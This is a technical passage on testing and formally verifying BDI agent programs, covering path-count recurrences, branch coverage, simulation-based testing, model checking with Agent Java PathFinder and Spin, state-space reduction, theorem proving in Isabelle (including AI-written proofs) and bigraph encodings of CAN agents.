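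With recovery, the robot can reach the waypoint in four ways: by the left aisle, by the right aisle, by the right aisle after the left has failed, or by the left aisle after the right has failed. It can fail to reach the waypoint in two ways, because it can try and fail in the two aisles in either order. Likewise, it can get a reading in four ways and fail to get one in two. One of the two main plans can then fail in 31 ways.

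| Step at which the plan fails | Ways without recovery | Ways with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the trip | 1 | 1 |
| Reach the waypoint | 2 | 2 |
| Lower the arm | 2 | 4 |
| Get a reading | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Raise the arm | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Total | 13 | 31 |

Without recovery, the survey can fail in 2 × 13 = 26 ways, which makes 34 paths in all. With recovery, each main plan can succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways and fail in 31. The survey succeeds if the first plan works (2 × 16 = 32 paths) or if the first fails and the second works (2 × 31 × 16 = 992 paths). It fails only if both plans fail (2 × 31 × 31 = 1,922 paths), for a total of 2,946 paths.

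### The general recurrences

Winikoff and Cranefield assume a uniform tree. Every goal has *j* applicable plans, and every plan above the lowest level has *k* sub-goals, with ℓ actions before, between and after them. Plans at the lowest level have ℓ actions and no sub-goals. Let S and F be the numbers of successful and failed paths, g_d a goal with *d* layers of goals (counting its own), and p_d a plan with *d* layers of goals below it. For plans,

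S(p₀) = 1 and F(p₀) = ℓ

S(p_d) = S(g_d)^k

F(p_d) = ℓ + (F(g_d) + ℓ·S(g_d)) × (1 + S(g_d) + … + S(g_d)^(k−1))

For goals without recovery, both numbers are simply multiplied by *j*:

S(g_d) = j·S(p_(d−1)) and F(g_d) = j·F(p_(d−1))

For goals with recovery,

F(g_d) = j!·F(p_(d−1))^j

S(g_d) = Σ [j!/(j−i)!]·F(p_(d−1))^(i−1)·S(p_(d−1)), summed over i = 1, …, j

The *i*-th term of the sum counts the paths on which *i* − 1 plans fail before one succeeds, and the factorials count the orders in which the agent can try them. For the survey robot, j = k = d = 2 and ℓ = 1.

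A third layer of goals brings the tree to 62 actions. The number of paths rises to 742 without recovery and to about 25 trillion with it. A computer testing a thousand paths a second would need nearly 800 years to test all 25 trillion.

### How far the numbers apply

To check the model, Winikoff and Cranefield programmed two small trees in JACK, an industrial-strength BDI platform, and made JACK explore every choice. It produced exactly the 6 and 162 paths that the model predicted. The recurrences apply to a Jason agent only if its programmer has written contingency plans that try the alternatives in turn.

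They also let the agent try its plans in any order, because which plans are applicable may change over time. An agent that always takes the first applicable plan in the library has fewer paths. If every plan stays applicable, the count has no factorials, and the survey robot has 144 paths instead of 2,946. With a third layer it has about 55 million instead of 25 trillion, but that is still a lot to test.

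Real trees are also not uniform, so Winikoff and Cranefield analysed a business-process application at Daimler with 57 goals, in which only the lowest level offered a choice of plans. Even with a single action in each plan, the application had about 1.1 million paths without recovery and 1.6 trillion with it. Its developers had reported that getting the guards right for all ten of their test scenarios was a major challenge.

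The recurrences cover one goal at a time, so they leave out interleaved intentions. Two surveys of five steps each can be interleaved in 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 ways. If each survey has eight failure-free paths, the two together have 8 × 8 × 252 = 16,128 failure-free paths.

Recovery gives an agent more ways to fail but makes it fail less often. If each action of the survey robot fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, recovery cuts the chance that the survey fails from 23% to 2%. For a tree with three plans per goal, three sub-goals per plan and four layers, Winikoff and Cranefield calculate a drop from 98% to under 1%. The benefit is smaller if the plan library has gaps. With a 5% chance at each choice that no plan applies, the larger tree fails 16.5% of the time. The benefit also depends on actions failing independently, and a worn wheel motor could cause both the left-aisle and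 the right-aisle plan to fail.

This robustness makes testing harder. Almost two thirds of the survey robot's paths end in failure, but only about 2% of random runs would.

### Settling for every branch

Covering every path is a strict standard that ordinary software cannot meet either. A loop-free program of 62 statements can have up to 7 billion paths, although few programs come close to that. Ignoring paths with many failures helps with small trees. For example, only 426 of the survey robot's 2,946 paths contain two failures or fewer. But a tree with three plans per goal, three sub-goals per plan and three layers still has about 10⁴⁸ paths when at most a tenth of the actions on a path may fail.

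Software engineers commonly treat branch coverage as the minimum. The tests must together follow every branch of the program at least once, but not every combination of branches. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) calculates how many tests this takes for four uniform trees. The last column gives the most tests that a conventional program of the same size could need if 1% of its statements were exception handlers, which is a realistic share.

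| Plans per goal | Sub-goals per plan | Layers | Actions | Paths with recovery | Tests to cover every branch | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 62 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 141 | 122 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 363 | 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 776 | 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 627 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸⁵ | 10,777 | 4,362 |

Automated testing can run this many tests. The agent program needs more tests than the conventional one in three of the four cases, so agents are usually harder to test by this standard too, though by a much smaller margin. Switching off recovery removes nearly all the paths but saves few tests.

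Branch coverage can miss faults that depend on what happened earlier. If the survey robot's northern plan fails after lowering the sensor arm, and the robot starts the southern plan with the arm still down, it will drag the arm along the floor. A set of tests can cover every branch without revealing this if the southern plan's announcement happens to fail in every test that starts with the arm down. *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016), an earlier version of the analysis with somewhat lower counts, acknowledges that agents may be more sensitive to their history than other software, which is an argument for covering paths as well as branches.

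### Automatic tests for GOAL programs

After a test runs a path, someone still has to decide whether the agent behaved correctly, and knowing whether it achieved its goal is not enough to decide this. A traffic controller could achieve its goal by wrongly turning every light at a junction green, and an agent that fails to reach its destination may have behaved correctly if the only bridge there is closed.

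Koeman (2019), in *Tools for Developing Cognitive Agents*, developed a way to write such judgements down for GOAL agents and check them automatically. Programmers attach conditions to a module, which is a group of rules. Some conditions must hold when the module starts or ends, and two other kinds apply while it runs. "Never *p*" corresponds to □¬p, and "*p* leads to *q*" to □(p → ◇q). Since a test has to end, the software judges "*p* leads to *q*" when the module finishes or time runs out. Stopping a test early can produce a false alarm, because the agent might have achieved *q* a moment later.

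Koeman also provides ten templates for common mistakes with percepts, goals and actions. One checks that a percept reaches the belief base, and another checks that the agent never holds two goals of the same kind when it should hold only one.

The main trial used 20 programs for a simulated robot that collects coloured blocks from rooms and delivers them in a set order. Winikoff had already found 82 failures in these programs by hand. The automatic tests found 72 of them at first. The other ten occurred only when someone paused the agent while the simulation kept running, so that reports from two rooms arrived together. Once Koeman added pauses, the tests found all 82, plus 20 that the manual inspection had missed. In ten further programs with stricter requirements, the tests found 53 failures.

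Koeman's claim that the repaired programs are free of failures covers only the stated requirements and the runs tried. The pauses show how much the result can depend on which runs are chosen.

Reproducing a failure can also be difficult. Koeman ran student programs almost 23,000 times, which took about 330 hours. For 84 programs with a single agent, one run reproduced every known failure. For 42 programs with three agents, it took 11 runs on average and as many as 300 in a few cases. A failure that occurs in one run out of 300 has a 72% chance of not showing up in any of 100 runs.

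Among 94 pairs of students who used the tests in an assignment, those who wrote more conditions tended to have slightly fewer failures in their final programs. The students were unenthusiastic, rating the tests' effectiveness at 1.1 out of 3 on average. They complained that tests were slow and failures hard to reproduce, partly because the simulation generated a new random world for each run.

### Simulating the program that will run

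A simulator can make runs repeatable, but many simulators cannot run BDI programs directly. Developers may then have to write a second version of the agent for the simulator, and tests of that version may not apply to the original. In *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026) avoid writing a second version by connecting JaKtA to Alchemist, a general-purpose simulator that advances time from one event to the next.

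For test runs to be repeatable, the agent must get the time, random numbers, percepts and messages through an interface, and act through it as well. On a real robot, the interface connects to the clock, sensors, network and motors. In a test, a simulator replaces all of these, so the same random seed reproduces the same run. Testers can then repeat a failure, but they still have to find it first.

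The results also depend on how much of the reasoning cycle the simulator treats as a single event. For example, a person might step in front of a robot during the half-second it deliberates between sensing a clear path and driving off. A simulator that treats sensing, deliberating and driving off as one event cannot produce this case.

| One event in the simulation | Can the person step in between sensing and driving? |
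|---|---|
| One cycle of every agent | No |
| One cycle of one agent | No |
| One phase (sensing, deliberating or acting) of one agent | Yes |

The first option also makes all agents run at the same speed, which hides faults that arise when one agent overtakes another. Jason's own simulation mode works this way. The third is the most realistic but takes more work to build and more computing time. Baiardi and colleagues use a simulated group of drones to show how the choice can produce misleading results.

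Developers can find some mistakes before there is a program to run. Yadav, Thangarajah and Sardina, in *Agent Design Consistency Checking via Planning*, use an automated planner to compare a design with its requirements. In their example, the requirements for a bookselling agent include checking the inventory, but none of the agent's plans does so. They tested the method on more than 16,000 randomly generated cases. The method shows only that at least one run of the design matches the requirements, so other runs may still skip a required step.

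### What tests contribute to a safety argument

A failed test proves there is a fault, if the test checks the right condition. Passed tests support a statistical claim, provided the runs are independent and resemble the conditions in which the robot will work. If *n* such runs produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Three thousand runs without a failure therefore support a claim of fewer than one failure in a thousand missions. A claim of fewer than one in a million would require three million runs, and a change to the plan library could mean starting again.

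Coverage figures show which parts of a program the tests never reached, which helps testers decide what to test next, but they do not provide a failure rate.

Winikoff and Cranefield conclude that testing a whole BDI system is not a feasible way to assure its behaviour. In 2014 they considered formal methods such as model checking a promising supplement, but not yet ready for agents of industrial size. In the meantime, they suggest treating agents somewhat like pilots, whom the authorities certify without proof that they will always act correctly. They also suggest adding safeguards such as a co-pilot.

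The Scout Mini's safety agent is a safeguard of this kind, and it is small enough to test completely by the path standard. Its only plan contains one action, the stop order, so there are two paths, one where the order succeeds and one where it fails.

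## Model checking an agent program

If an agent runs for ten cycles and can receive any of four inputs in each, a tester would need 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 runs to try every sequence. If those runs reach only six states between them, a model checker can cover them all by examining each state once with each of the four inputs. This also covers longer runs, because they reach no new states.

### A toy agent with two rules

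In *Verifying autonomous systems*, a later paper with the same title as the 2013 article, Dennis introduces the method with an agent that has two rules:

1. If you believe there is an obstacle, stop.
2. If you believe there is a path, follow it.

The percepts "obstacle" and "path" can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations. The first rule has priority, so the agent should stop if it perceives both. The requirement is that an agent that believes there is an obstacle will try to stop:

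□(B obstacle → ◇ A stop)

Here A stop means that the agent's latest action was to stop.

The states depend on how the agent runs. Suppose that in each cycle it receives one of the four combinations, replaces its old beliefs with it, applies the first rule that fits, and acts. The model checker records the beliefs and the latest action at the end of each cycle. The last column below shows a faulty version of the program in which the second rule comes first.

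| State | Beliefs | Latest action, correct version | Latest action, faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither | none yet | none yet |
| 2 | neither | stop | stop |
| 3 | neither | follow | follow |
| 4 | obstacle | stop | stop |
| 5 | path | follow | follow |
| 6 | both | stop | follow |

Without percepts, no rule applies and the latest action does not change, which is why three states have no beliefs. Each state has four successors, one for each combination of percepts, so there are 24 transitions. In the correct version, the agent believes there is an obstacle only in states 4 and 6, and its latest action in both is "stop". The requirement therefore holds on every run.

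### The search for a violating run

A model checker looks for a run that satisfies the negation of the requirement:

◇(B obstacle ∧ □¬A stop)

In words: at some point the agent believes there is an obstacle, and from then on its latest action is never "stop". The model checker converts this formula into a Büchi automaton, a small machine that reads a run one state at a time. The automaton accepts an infinite run if it can pass through an "accepting" state infinitely often. For this formula it needs two states:

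- It starts in "watching" and can stay there whatever it reads. If the agent believes there is an obstacle and its latest action is not "stop", the automaton can also move to "violated".
- In "violated", the accepting state, it can stay only while the agent's latest action is not "stop". Once the agent stops, this attempt to find a violation ends.

The search runs the program and the automaton side by side and stores pairs of a program state and an automaton state. Wherever there is a choice, it takes one option and comes back later for the others. A loop of pairs that passes through "violated" is a violation, since the agent could repeat it forever.

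With the correct program, the automaton never leaves "watching" and the search ends after six pairs. The faulty program has nine reachable pairs, and the search can return this counterexample:

| Step | Percepts | Program state | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1 (neither, no action yet) | watching |
| 1 | obstacle, path | 6 (both, follow) | violated |
| 2 | obstacle, path | 6 (both, follow) | violated |

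Step 2 repeats the pair from step 1, which closes the loop. The robot follows the path towards the obstacle for as long as it perceives both.

A tester could easily miss this fault. Three tests (no percepts, only an obstacle, and only a path) cover every branch of the faulty program, and it passes all three. Dennis reports that the mistakes the method detects are typically of this kind, where the programmer has not correctly specified what to do when several things happen at once.

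Since "eventually" sets no deadline, the search finds the fault only because the robot never stops on some runs. If the path always disappeared before the obstacle did in the environment model, the faulty program would pass. The stricter formula □(B obstacle → A stop) would still catch the fault. But a Gwendolen agent needs at least one more cycle to act on a new belief, so even the correct program would violate it.

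### Agent Java PathFinder

For a real agent, Agent Java PathFinder generates the states by running the agent program. The program runs on an interpreter, which developers write in Java with the toolkit of Dennis and colleagues. The interpreter runs on the virtual machine of Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs. That virtual machine is itself a Java program and runs on an ordinary Java virtual machine.

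An ordinary virtual machine carries out one run of a program. Java PathFinder's can save the complete state of a run, return to it and continue differently. It branches wherever the program makes a random choice, for example about which percepts arrive, and wherever several threads could run next. Each agent has its own thread. The search repeats the following steps:

1. One agent runs through one reasoning cycle.
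2. The tool works out which of the basic statements in the property, such as "the agent believes there is an obstacle", are now true.
3. The virtual machine compares the new state with those it has already visited. If the state is new, the run continues. Otherwise the virtual machine backtracks to the last choice with an untried option.

*Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, by Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, describes an early version that also ran the property's automaton inside Java PathFinder's slow virtual machine. Later versions keep a second, much smaller record on the ordinary virtual machine. It contains only numbered states, the transitions between them, and the truth value of each basic statement in each state. The search for a violating loop runs much faster because it uses this record.

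Because Java PathFinder does not require every thread to run, it would by default explore runs in which one agent acts forever and the others never start. Many "eventually" requirements on the other agents would then fail. The toolkit therefore puts an agent's thread to sleep when the agent has nothing to do.

Because the tool runs the program itself, nobody has to write a separate model of the agent and keep it up to date. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives this as a reason to choose a BDI agent, and adds that the check does not slow the robot down because it takes place before deployment. The tool can also check programs in several agent languages. Dennis and colleagues needed about two weeks to write a GOAL interpreter with the toolkit and one week to write one for SAAPL. They then checked a system in which Gwendolen, GOAL and SAAPL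 agents worked together.

### What a property can refer to

The property language adds five operators to linear temporal logic, which describes what is "always" or "eventually" true along a run. Each operator tests a property of the current state.

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B(*ag*, *f*) | *f* follows from the beliefs of agent *ag* |
| G(*ag*, *f*) | *f* is among the agent's goals |
| I(*ag*, *f*) | *f* is among its goals and it has selected a plan for it |
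| A(*ag*, *f*) | The last action that changed the environment was *f*, performed by *ag* |
| P(*f*) | *f* is a percept that holds in the environment |

Users can combine these with "not", "or" and two temporal operators. φ U ψ ("until") requires ψ to become true at some point and φ to hold in every state before that. φ R ψ ("release") requires ψ to hold up to and including the first state in which φ is true, or forever if there is no such state. ◇φ is the special case "true U φ", and □φ is the special case "false R φ".

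Comparing G and I can reveal that a robot is stuck. If the Gwendolen patrol robot ends up at waypoint 3, it keeps its goal of reaching waypoint 2 but never finds a plan, which violates □(G at(2) → ◇ I at(2)). A model checker would find this violation if the environment model allowed the first move to end at waypoint 3.

The action operator needs care because it refers to the agent's last action, however long ago the agent performed it. Suppose a robot must send an alarm whenever it detects a leak. It sends one for the first leak, then detects a second leak and does nothing. The requirement □(B leak → ◇ A send_alarm) still holds, because the robot's last action was sending the alarm.

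"Believes" is a query to the agent's store, as it is in a plan's guard. The operators apply only to single statements, so a user cannot nest them to write "robot 1 believes that robot 2 believes the door is open". The statements also cannot contain variables, so a requirement on all waypoints has to list each one.

There is no operator for "in the next state" either. Dennis, Fisher and Webster explain in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* that it would complicate the algorithm, and that it is unclear what should count as the next step of a BDI program. It could be the next rule the interpreter applies or the next full cycle.

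### How large and how slow

Dennis and colleagues published the first full set of measurements in their 2011 paper. They checked six properties of their task-sharing program, using three agents and one task, *g*.

| Property | States |
|---|---|
| Agent 2 or agent 3 eventually has the goal *g* | 79 |
| Agent 2 or agent 3 eventually intends *g* | 79 |
| *g* eventually holds in the environment | 106 |
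| Agent 1 eventually believes *g* | 152 |
| Whenever agent 2 has the goal *g*, it eventually performs *g* | 281 |
| Whenever agent 3 has the goal of answering agent 1's request, eventually agent 2 believes it has the contract or agent 3 performs its action | 294 |

The temporal operators mattered more than whether a property was about beliefs, goals or actions. The search can stop exploring a run as soon as an "eventually" requirement is met. The first four figures fit this, since an agent first takes on the task, then makes *g* true, and only then does agent 1 find out. The last two requirements apply throughout a run, so the search has to continue.

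Adding agents made the number of states grow exponentially. If each agent could be in ten states independently of the others, two agents would have 100 joint states and five would have 100,000. Dennis and colleagues tried auctions with an auctioneer and several bidders, and the task-sharing program with up to six agents.

They verified that the highest bidder in the auctions eventually believes it has won. But in the basic program for four agents, the auctioneer's only plan for choosing a winner looks for a bid of exactly 200. The check therefore covers one set of bids and doesn't show that the auctioneer can compare bids in general.

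Their slowest example had two robots clearing rubbish from a five-by-five grid. One searches for rubbish and carries it to the other, which burns it. Earlier researchers had checked the same property of this system with Spin, a fast and widely used model checker, and with an older tool built on Java PathFinder.

| Tool | States | Time | States per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin | 333,413 | 65 seconds | 5,100 |
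| Older tool on Java PathFinder | 236,946 | 18 hours | 3.7 |
| Agent Java PathFinder | 23,655 | 9 hours | 0.7 |

Agent Java PathFinder explored a tenth as many states as the older tool but only halved the time, because it spent about five times as long on each one. Spin was still about 500 times faster overall. Dennis and colleagues caution that Java PathFinder itself had changed between the two tests. They mainly wanted to know whether supporting many languages would make the tool slower than one built for AgentSpeak alone, and on this example it did not.

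### Reducing the number of states

Most of the states of a running Java program have nothing to do with the agent's decisions. Atomic sections, stretches of code in which the model checker may not backtrack, reduce the number of states by counting all the steps inside them as one. Bordini and colleagues measured the effect on a single agent that has to pick up an object. Even this program has two threads, one for the agent and one for its environment. Plain Java PathFinder visited 11,080 states in about seven minutes, while Agent Java PathFinder visited 11 states in four seconds. Treating the agents' start-up as one step typically saved 30–40% of the time by itself, because the search goes through the start-up repeatedly.

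The model checker must also recognise when it has returned to a state. If the interpreter counted its cycles, the toy agent's six states would become infinitely many, because no count ever repeats. Developers can mark such a counter so that Java PathFinder ignores it. But if a plan depended on the counter, ignoring it would merge states in which the agent behaves differently, and the search could miss a fault. Developers also have to store sets in a fixed order, or the beliefs "obstacle, path" and "path, obstacle" would look like different states.

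Evaluating the property once per reasoning cycle, rather than after every rule the interpreter applies, also reduces the work of model checking. The check then misses any belief that appears and disappears within the same cycle, so Bordini and colleagues warn users to avoid properties that depend on changes within a cycle.

Slicing removes parts of the agent program that cannot affect the property being checked. Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher illustrate it with a cruise control program in *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification*. The property is that the car accelerates only when it believes this is safe. The slicer builds a graph of which steps and beliefs can lead to which others, and keeps the plans that can lead to acceleration. Plans that only brake or hold the speed can be removed, because in the environment model the percepts do not depend on what the car does.

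An earlier slicer had cut the checking time for one property by 61%, but it ignored the order of steps and the agent's initial goals. The new version uses both, removing plans that the agent can never reach and shortening others. Winikoff and colleagues left a proof of its correctness to future work. Without that proof, a user has to trust that the slicer has not removed the plan that contains the fault.

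Similar methods work for GOAL. In *State Space Reduction for Model Checking Agent Programs*, Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2012) combined slicing with partial-order reduction, which avoids trying different orders of steps when the order makes no difference. They found performance in line with results for ordinary programs.

### Handing the states to a faster checker

Generating the states takes most of the time, and Agent Java PathFinder normally generates them again for each new property. Dennis, Fisher and Webster therefore had it save the numbered states in Promela, the input language of Spin. Each state becomes a label followed by the truth values of the basic statements and a jump to the next state. Spin can then check one property after another on the saved file.

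They tried this on a program that coordinates four satellites. Generating the states took between five and nine minutes, and Spin then took only 2 to 22 seconds. The export saved little time for a single property. For all six properties, generating the states once and checking them in Spin would take about ten minutes, whereas Agent Java PathFinder took 37 minutes for the first five and ran out of memory for its call stack on the sixth. The journal version, *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, describes the gain in efficiency as potential.

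Exporting to Spin also has drawbacks. The tool must generate every state, because it can no longer abandon a run once a particular requirement is met. If the check is evidence for certification, the developers may have to show that both Spin and Agent Java PathFinder are fit for the purpose. However, Spin has had decades of development, and Dennis and colleagues concede that there is much less assurance that their own temporal-logic checker is correct. The same export method also works with Prism, a model checker for probabilistic systems.

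The idea came from Hunter and colleagues. In 2013 they built a Java simulator for Brahms, a language for modelling work practices, and used Java PathFinder to turn Brahms programs into Promela. They showed that this was feasible on examples from air traffic control and health care, but their tool worked only for Brahms and did not directly handle beliefs and intentions.

An older way to use Spin is to translate agent programs into Promela, without going through Java. *Verifying multi-agent programs by model checking* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2006) describes automatic translations of AgentSpeak programs into either Promela or Java. According to *Encoding BDI Syntax with Theories in Event-B* (Xu, Rivière and colleagues, 2026), the Promela version works for a restricted part of AgentSpeak. It replaces names with integers, limits the size of the belief base and the event queue, and in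 effect produces an AgentSpeak interpreter written in Promela.

| Route | What supplies the states | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate AgentSpeak for Spin | An interpreter in Promela | Fast | A new translator for every language; stores of limited size |
| Agent Java PathFinder alone | The Java interpreter running the program | Checks the program that will run | Slow |
| Agent Java PathFinder, then Spin | A saved record of the Java run | Fast after the first property | Must generate every state; a second tool to trust |

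Dennis and colleagues cite a 2010 comparison of model checkers for GOAL, which concluded that all the approaches built on existing model checkers were similarly slow. However, Spin took 65 seconds to check the rubbish-collecting robots, which suggests that a translation made for one language can be faster.

### The tool today

Agent Java PathFinder is still in use. *The MCAPL Framework* (2024), released that July, lists its development as active, and Benjumea and colleagues used the tool for the Scout Mini in 2025. The MCAPL Project's *mcapl/mcapl* repository also contains Gwendolen and two variants of it, one for robots and spacecraft and one for ethical reasoning, as well as a version of GOAL.

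More recent timings are still in minutes for small programs. Dennis reports a check of a cruise control agent with four percepts, which can arrive in 2⁴ = 16 combinations each time the car acts. The check covered 4,906 states in 32 minutes. Ruling out some driver behaviour, such as pressing both pedals at once, reduced this to 1,677 states in just over 8 minutes. Both checks covered about three states a second, compared with 0.7 for the rubbish-collecting robots, but the programs were different and the computers probably were too. Each additional percept doubles the number of combinations, so ten would give 1,024.

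### Is the interpreter correct?

An agent program needs an interpreter to run, and the interpreter can contain mistakes. Agent Java PathFinder runs the interpreter as part of the check. If the interpreter applies a rule wrongly, the agent will go wrong in the check just as it would on the robot, and checking a property about its actions can reveal this. To that extent, the result does not depend on whether the interpreter follows the published rules of the language.

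This holds only if the robot uses the same interpreter. GOAL has a standard interpreter besides the one for model checking, and Dennis, Fisher and Webster admit that standard interpreters are often more efficient and more up to date. A developer who checks a program on one and runs it on the other assumes that the two behave alike. The toolkit's version of GOAL also differs from the published rules in some details, such as treating capabilities as plans. Dennis and colleagues did not prove that this version is equivalent to the published rules, though they thought a proof would be manageable.

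Even with a single interpreter, the code that is model checked differs slightly from the code that runs on the robot. The MCAPL Project repository includes alternative versions of some methods, which run only during model checking to save time. If one of them behaved differently from the original, the check would cover behaviour the robot does not have.

Mistakes in the belief query are particularly hard to find, because the agent and the property both use it. Suppose the interpreter failed to derive `skip(w4)` from `hot(w4)`. The robot would drive to the hot waypoint but still satisfy the requirement "never drive to a waypoint that you believe you should skip", because the requirement is checked with the same faulty query. A requirement that uses the percept operator, such as "never drive to waypoint 4 while the percept `hot(w4)` holds", would expose the mistake.

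Dennis and colleagues considered verifying the interpreters a significant task and left it out of their work. The repository has regression tests, which show whether a change has broken something that used to work. Dennis rewrote the rules of Gwendolen in 2017 because the language had changed several times since the rules were first published. A proof can use these rules as a definite reference, but they do not prove that the Java code follows them.

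Other researchers have encoded the rules of an agent language in software that checks proofs. Wright, Dennis and colleagues did this for a small language called SimpleBDI in *Formal Verification of BDI Agents* (2025), and Jensen did it for part of GOAL. According to Xu and colleagues, plans in both versions contain only actions, not sub-goals. They encoded the full grammar of CAN, including sub-goals and plans that run at the same time, but not yet the rules for running a program. None of these projects covers the Java interpreter that runs Gwendolen.

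## Proof, graph rewriting and probability as other ways to check agents

Agent Java PathFinder is slow because it runs the agent's interpreter to find every state the program can reach. Some methods work from a mathematical description of the agent instead. They can cover more cases or answer different questions, but someone has to check that the description matches the program.

### Proving properties of a GOAL agent

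A proof assistant is a program for writing formal proofs. It fills in some steps automatically, and a small core, the kernel, checks every step. In *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents*, Jensen used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify a GOAL agent. GOAL's designers had already published a logic for such proofs. Jensen encoded it in Isabelle and proved that its rules never lead to a false conclusion about an agent.

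The user describes each action with Hoare triples, written {φ} *a* {ψ}, where φ and ψ are statements about the agent's beliefs and goals. A triple means that if φ holds when the agent attempts action *a*, then ψ holds afterwards. Some triples specify an action's effects, and others, called frame axioms, specify what it leaves unchanged. If the agent attempts an action whose condition does not hold, nothing changes.

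Jensen's example agent has to fetch a block from a room and put it down in a drop zone. Suppose its programmer wants to prove a requirement φ, that the agent never believes it is in a room and in the drop zone at once. φ holds at the start, when the agent believes only that it is in the drop zone. The programmer then proves {φ} *b* {φ} for each action *b*.

| Action | Condition | Why φ still holds afterwards |
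|---|---|---|
| Go to a room | In the drop zone, not holding a block | "In a room" replaces "in the drop zone" |
| Go to the block | In a room, not at the block, not holding one | Neither belief about location changes |
| Pick up | At the block, not holding one | Neither belief about location changes |
| Go to the drop zone | In a room, holding a block | "In the drop zone" replaces "in a room" |
| Put down | In the drop zone, holding a block | Neither belief about location changes |

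A run is a sequence of single actions, so if a requirement holds at the start and every action preserves it, it holds throughout every run. Such a requirement is an invariant of the program. The proof for the first action needs a triple stating that the agent stops believing it is in the drop zone. The proof would fail if the description stated only that the agent gains the belief "in a room".

This method needs one proof per action, however many states there are. An agent with 40 independent yes-or-no beliefs has about a trillion possible belief bases, but if it has five actions, its programmer needs only five proofs and a check of the initial state.

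Jensen's theorem is more general. If {φ ∧ ¬ψ} *b* {φ ∨ ψ} holds for every action *b*, then φ, once true, stays true until ψ becomes true, or forever if ψ never does. An invariant is the case in which ψ is "false". To prove that ψ does become true, the user must also find an action that always makes ψ true when φ holds, and assume that the agent keeps attempting every action. Jensen linked five such steps to prove that the agent eventually believes it has collected the block.

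The encoding of the logic takes about 2,400 lines and the example another 1,100. The agent passes through only six states on the way to its goal, so a model checker could easily have checked it. The example therefore shows that the method works but does not test its advantage for large programs.

The framework handles one agent at a time and, like the property language of Agent Java PathFinder, has no variables. It assumes that only the agent's own actions change its beliefs and that each action has a fixed outcome, so the proof doesn't cover a percept that unexpectedly reports a dropped block. Jensen also simplified the example from real program code, and the proof applies to that simplified description.

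### What AI-written proofs change

Critics of theorem proving usually object that it takes scarce experts a long time. Jensen calls the expertise required its main drawback and admits that proofs about agents can be tedious to write by hand.

AI systems have greatly weakened this objection. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The company's model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, largely autonomously. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, written in Lean, another proof assistant. It is more than five times the size of Lean's main library, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform that tracked the theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whose project had been working on a Lean proof since 2024, acknowledged in Xena's *FLT* (2026)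 that Anthropic had finished first.

Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that a team of 1,000 AI agents reproduced a formal proof of the theorem two months later, using general tools and a shared database.

The September proof is about 3,700 times as long as Jensen's framework and example combined, and its mathematics is far harder. A shortage of experts is therefore no longer a strong reason to avoid proofs about agent programs. Proofs that need little expert time would also help when the plan library changes and someone has to verify the agent again. Users do not have to trust the AI system that wrote a proof, because the kernel checks it.

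The kernel does not check whether the theorem is the right one to prove. This was easy to settle for Fermat's Last Theorem because Lean's library already contained a statement of it, and Anthropic used a comparison program to confirm that the statement proved matched the library's. A robot's requirements have no such reference version. Jensen's theorem, for example, establishes that the agent will believe it has collected the block, but someone still has to decide whether that is good enough.

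The descriptions of the actions can also be wrong. Jensen's framework requires a proof that they do not contradict each other, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. It would reject a description in which picking up a block both creates the belief "holding" and leaves it unchanged. But it accepts the claim that picking up a block always works, even if the gripper sometimes slips, and an AI system could write a valid proof from that false claim.

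### Encoding CAN agents as graphs

Archibald and colleagues kept the exhaustive search of model checking but replaced the interpreter with a model of the language's rules. They used bigraphs, which were devised by the computer scientist Robin Milner. A bigraph consists of boxes that can contain other boxes, with links between them. Rewriting rules replace one pattern of boxes with another. Archibald and colleagues encoded a CAN agent's beliefs, desires, intentions and plans as separate regions, and linked each event to the plans that respond to it.

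In one example of the rewriting, the agent on its way to a conference owns a car but has no belief that the car works.

| What the intention contains | What the rules do next |
|---|---|
| The event "travel" | Replace the event with the plans linked to it |
| Car plan and flight plan | Check the guard of the car plan and select it |
| Car plan in progress, flight plan as backup | Look for the belief that the car works, and mark a failure |
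| Failure mark, flight plan as backup | Delete the failed plan and turn to the backup |
| Flight plan | Check its guard and select it |
| Flight plan in progress, no backup | Carry out its first step |

Getting from the first row to the last takes three CAN steps but at least 15 rewriting steps. Archibald and colleagues proved that every CAN step corresponds to a finite sequence of rewriting steps, and that the intermediate steps give the agent no additional choices. They warn that "in the next state" may therefore refer to an intermediate state in which the agent has not yet done anything new.

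The tool BigraphER applies the rules in every possible way and records the resulting states and transitions. It exports them to PRISM, which checks the temporal properties. Archibald and colleagues tried this on small programs for unmanned aircraft.

| Task | States | Transitions | Time to generate | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol an area indefinitely | 239 | 287 | 7.3 s | 0.08 s |
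| Analyse dust and take photos, one intention | 731 | 879 | 20.5 s | 0.01 s |
| The same, two intentions | 856 | 1,074 | 15.1 s | not checked |
| Retrieve an object despite possible faults | 644 | 922 | 80.0 s | 0.002 s |

The retrieval task has fewer states than the dust and photo tasks but took the longest to generate, because its graphs contain more boxes and pattern matching is slower.

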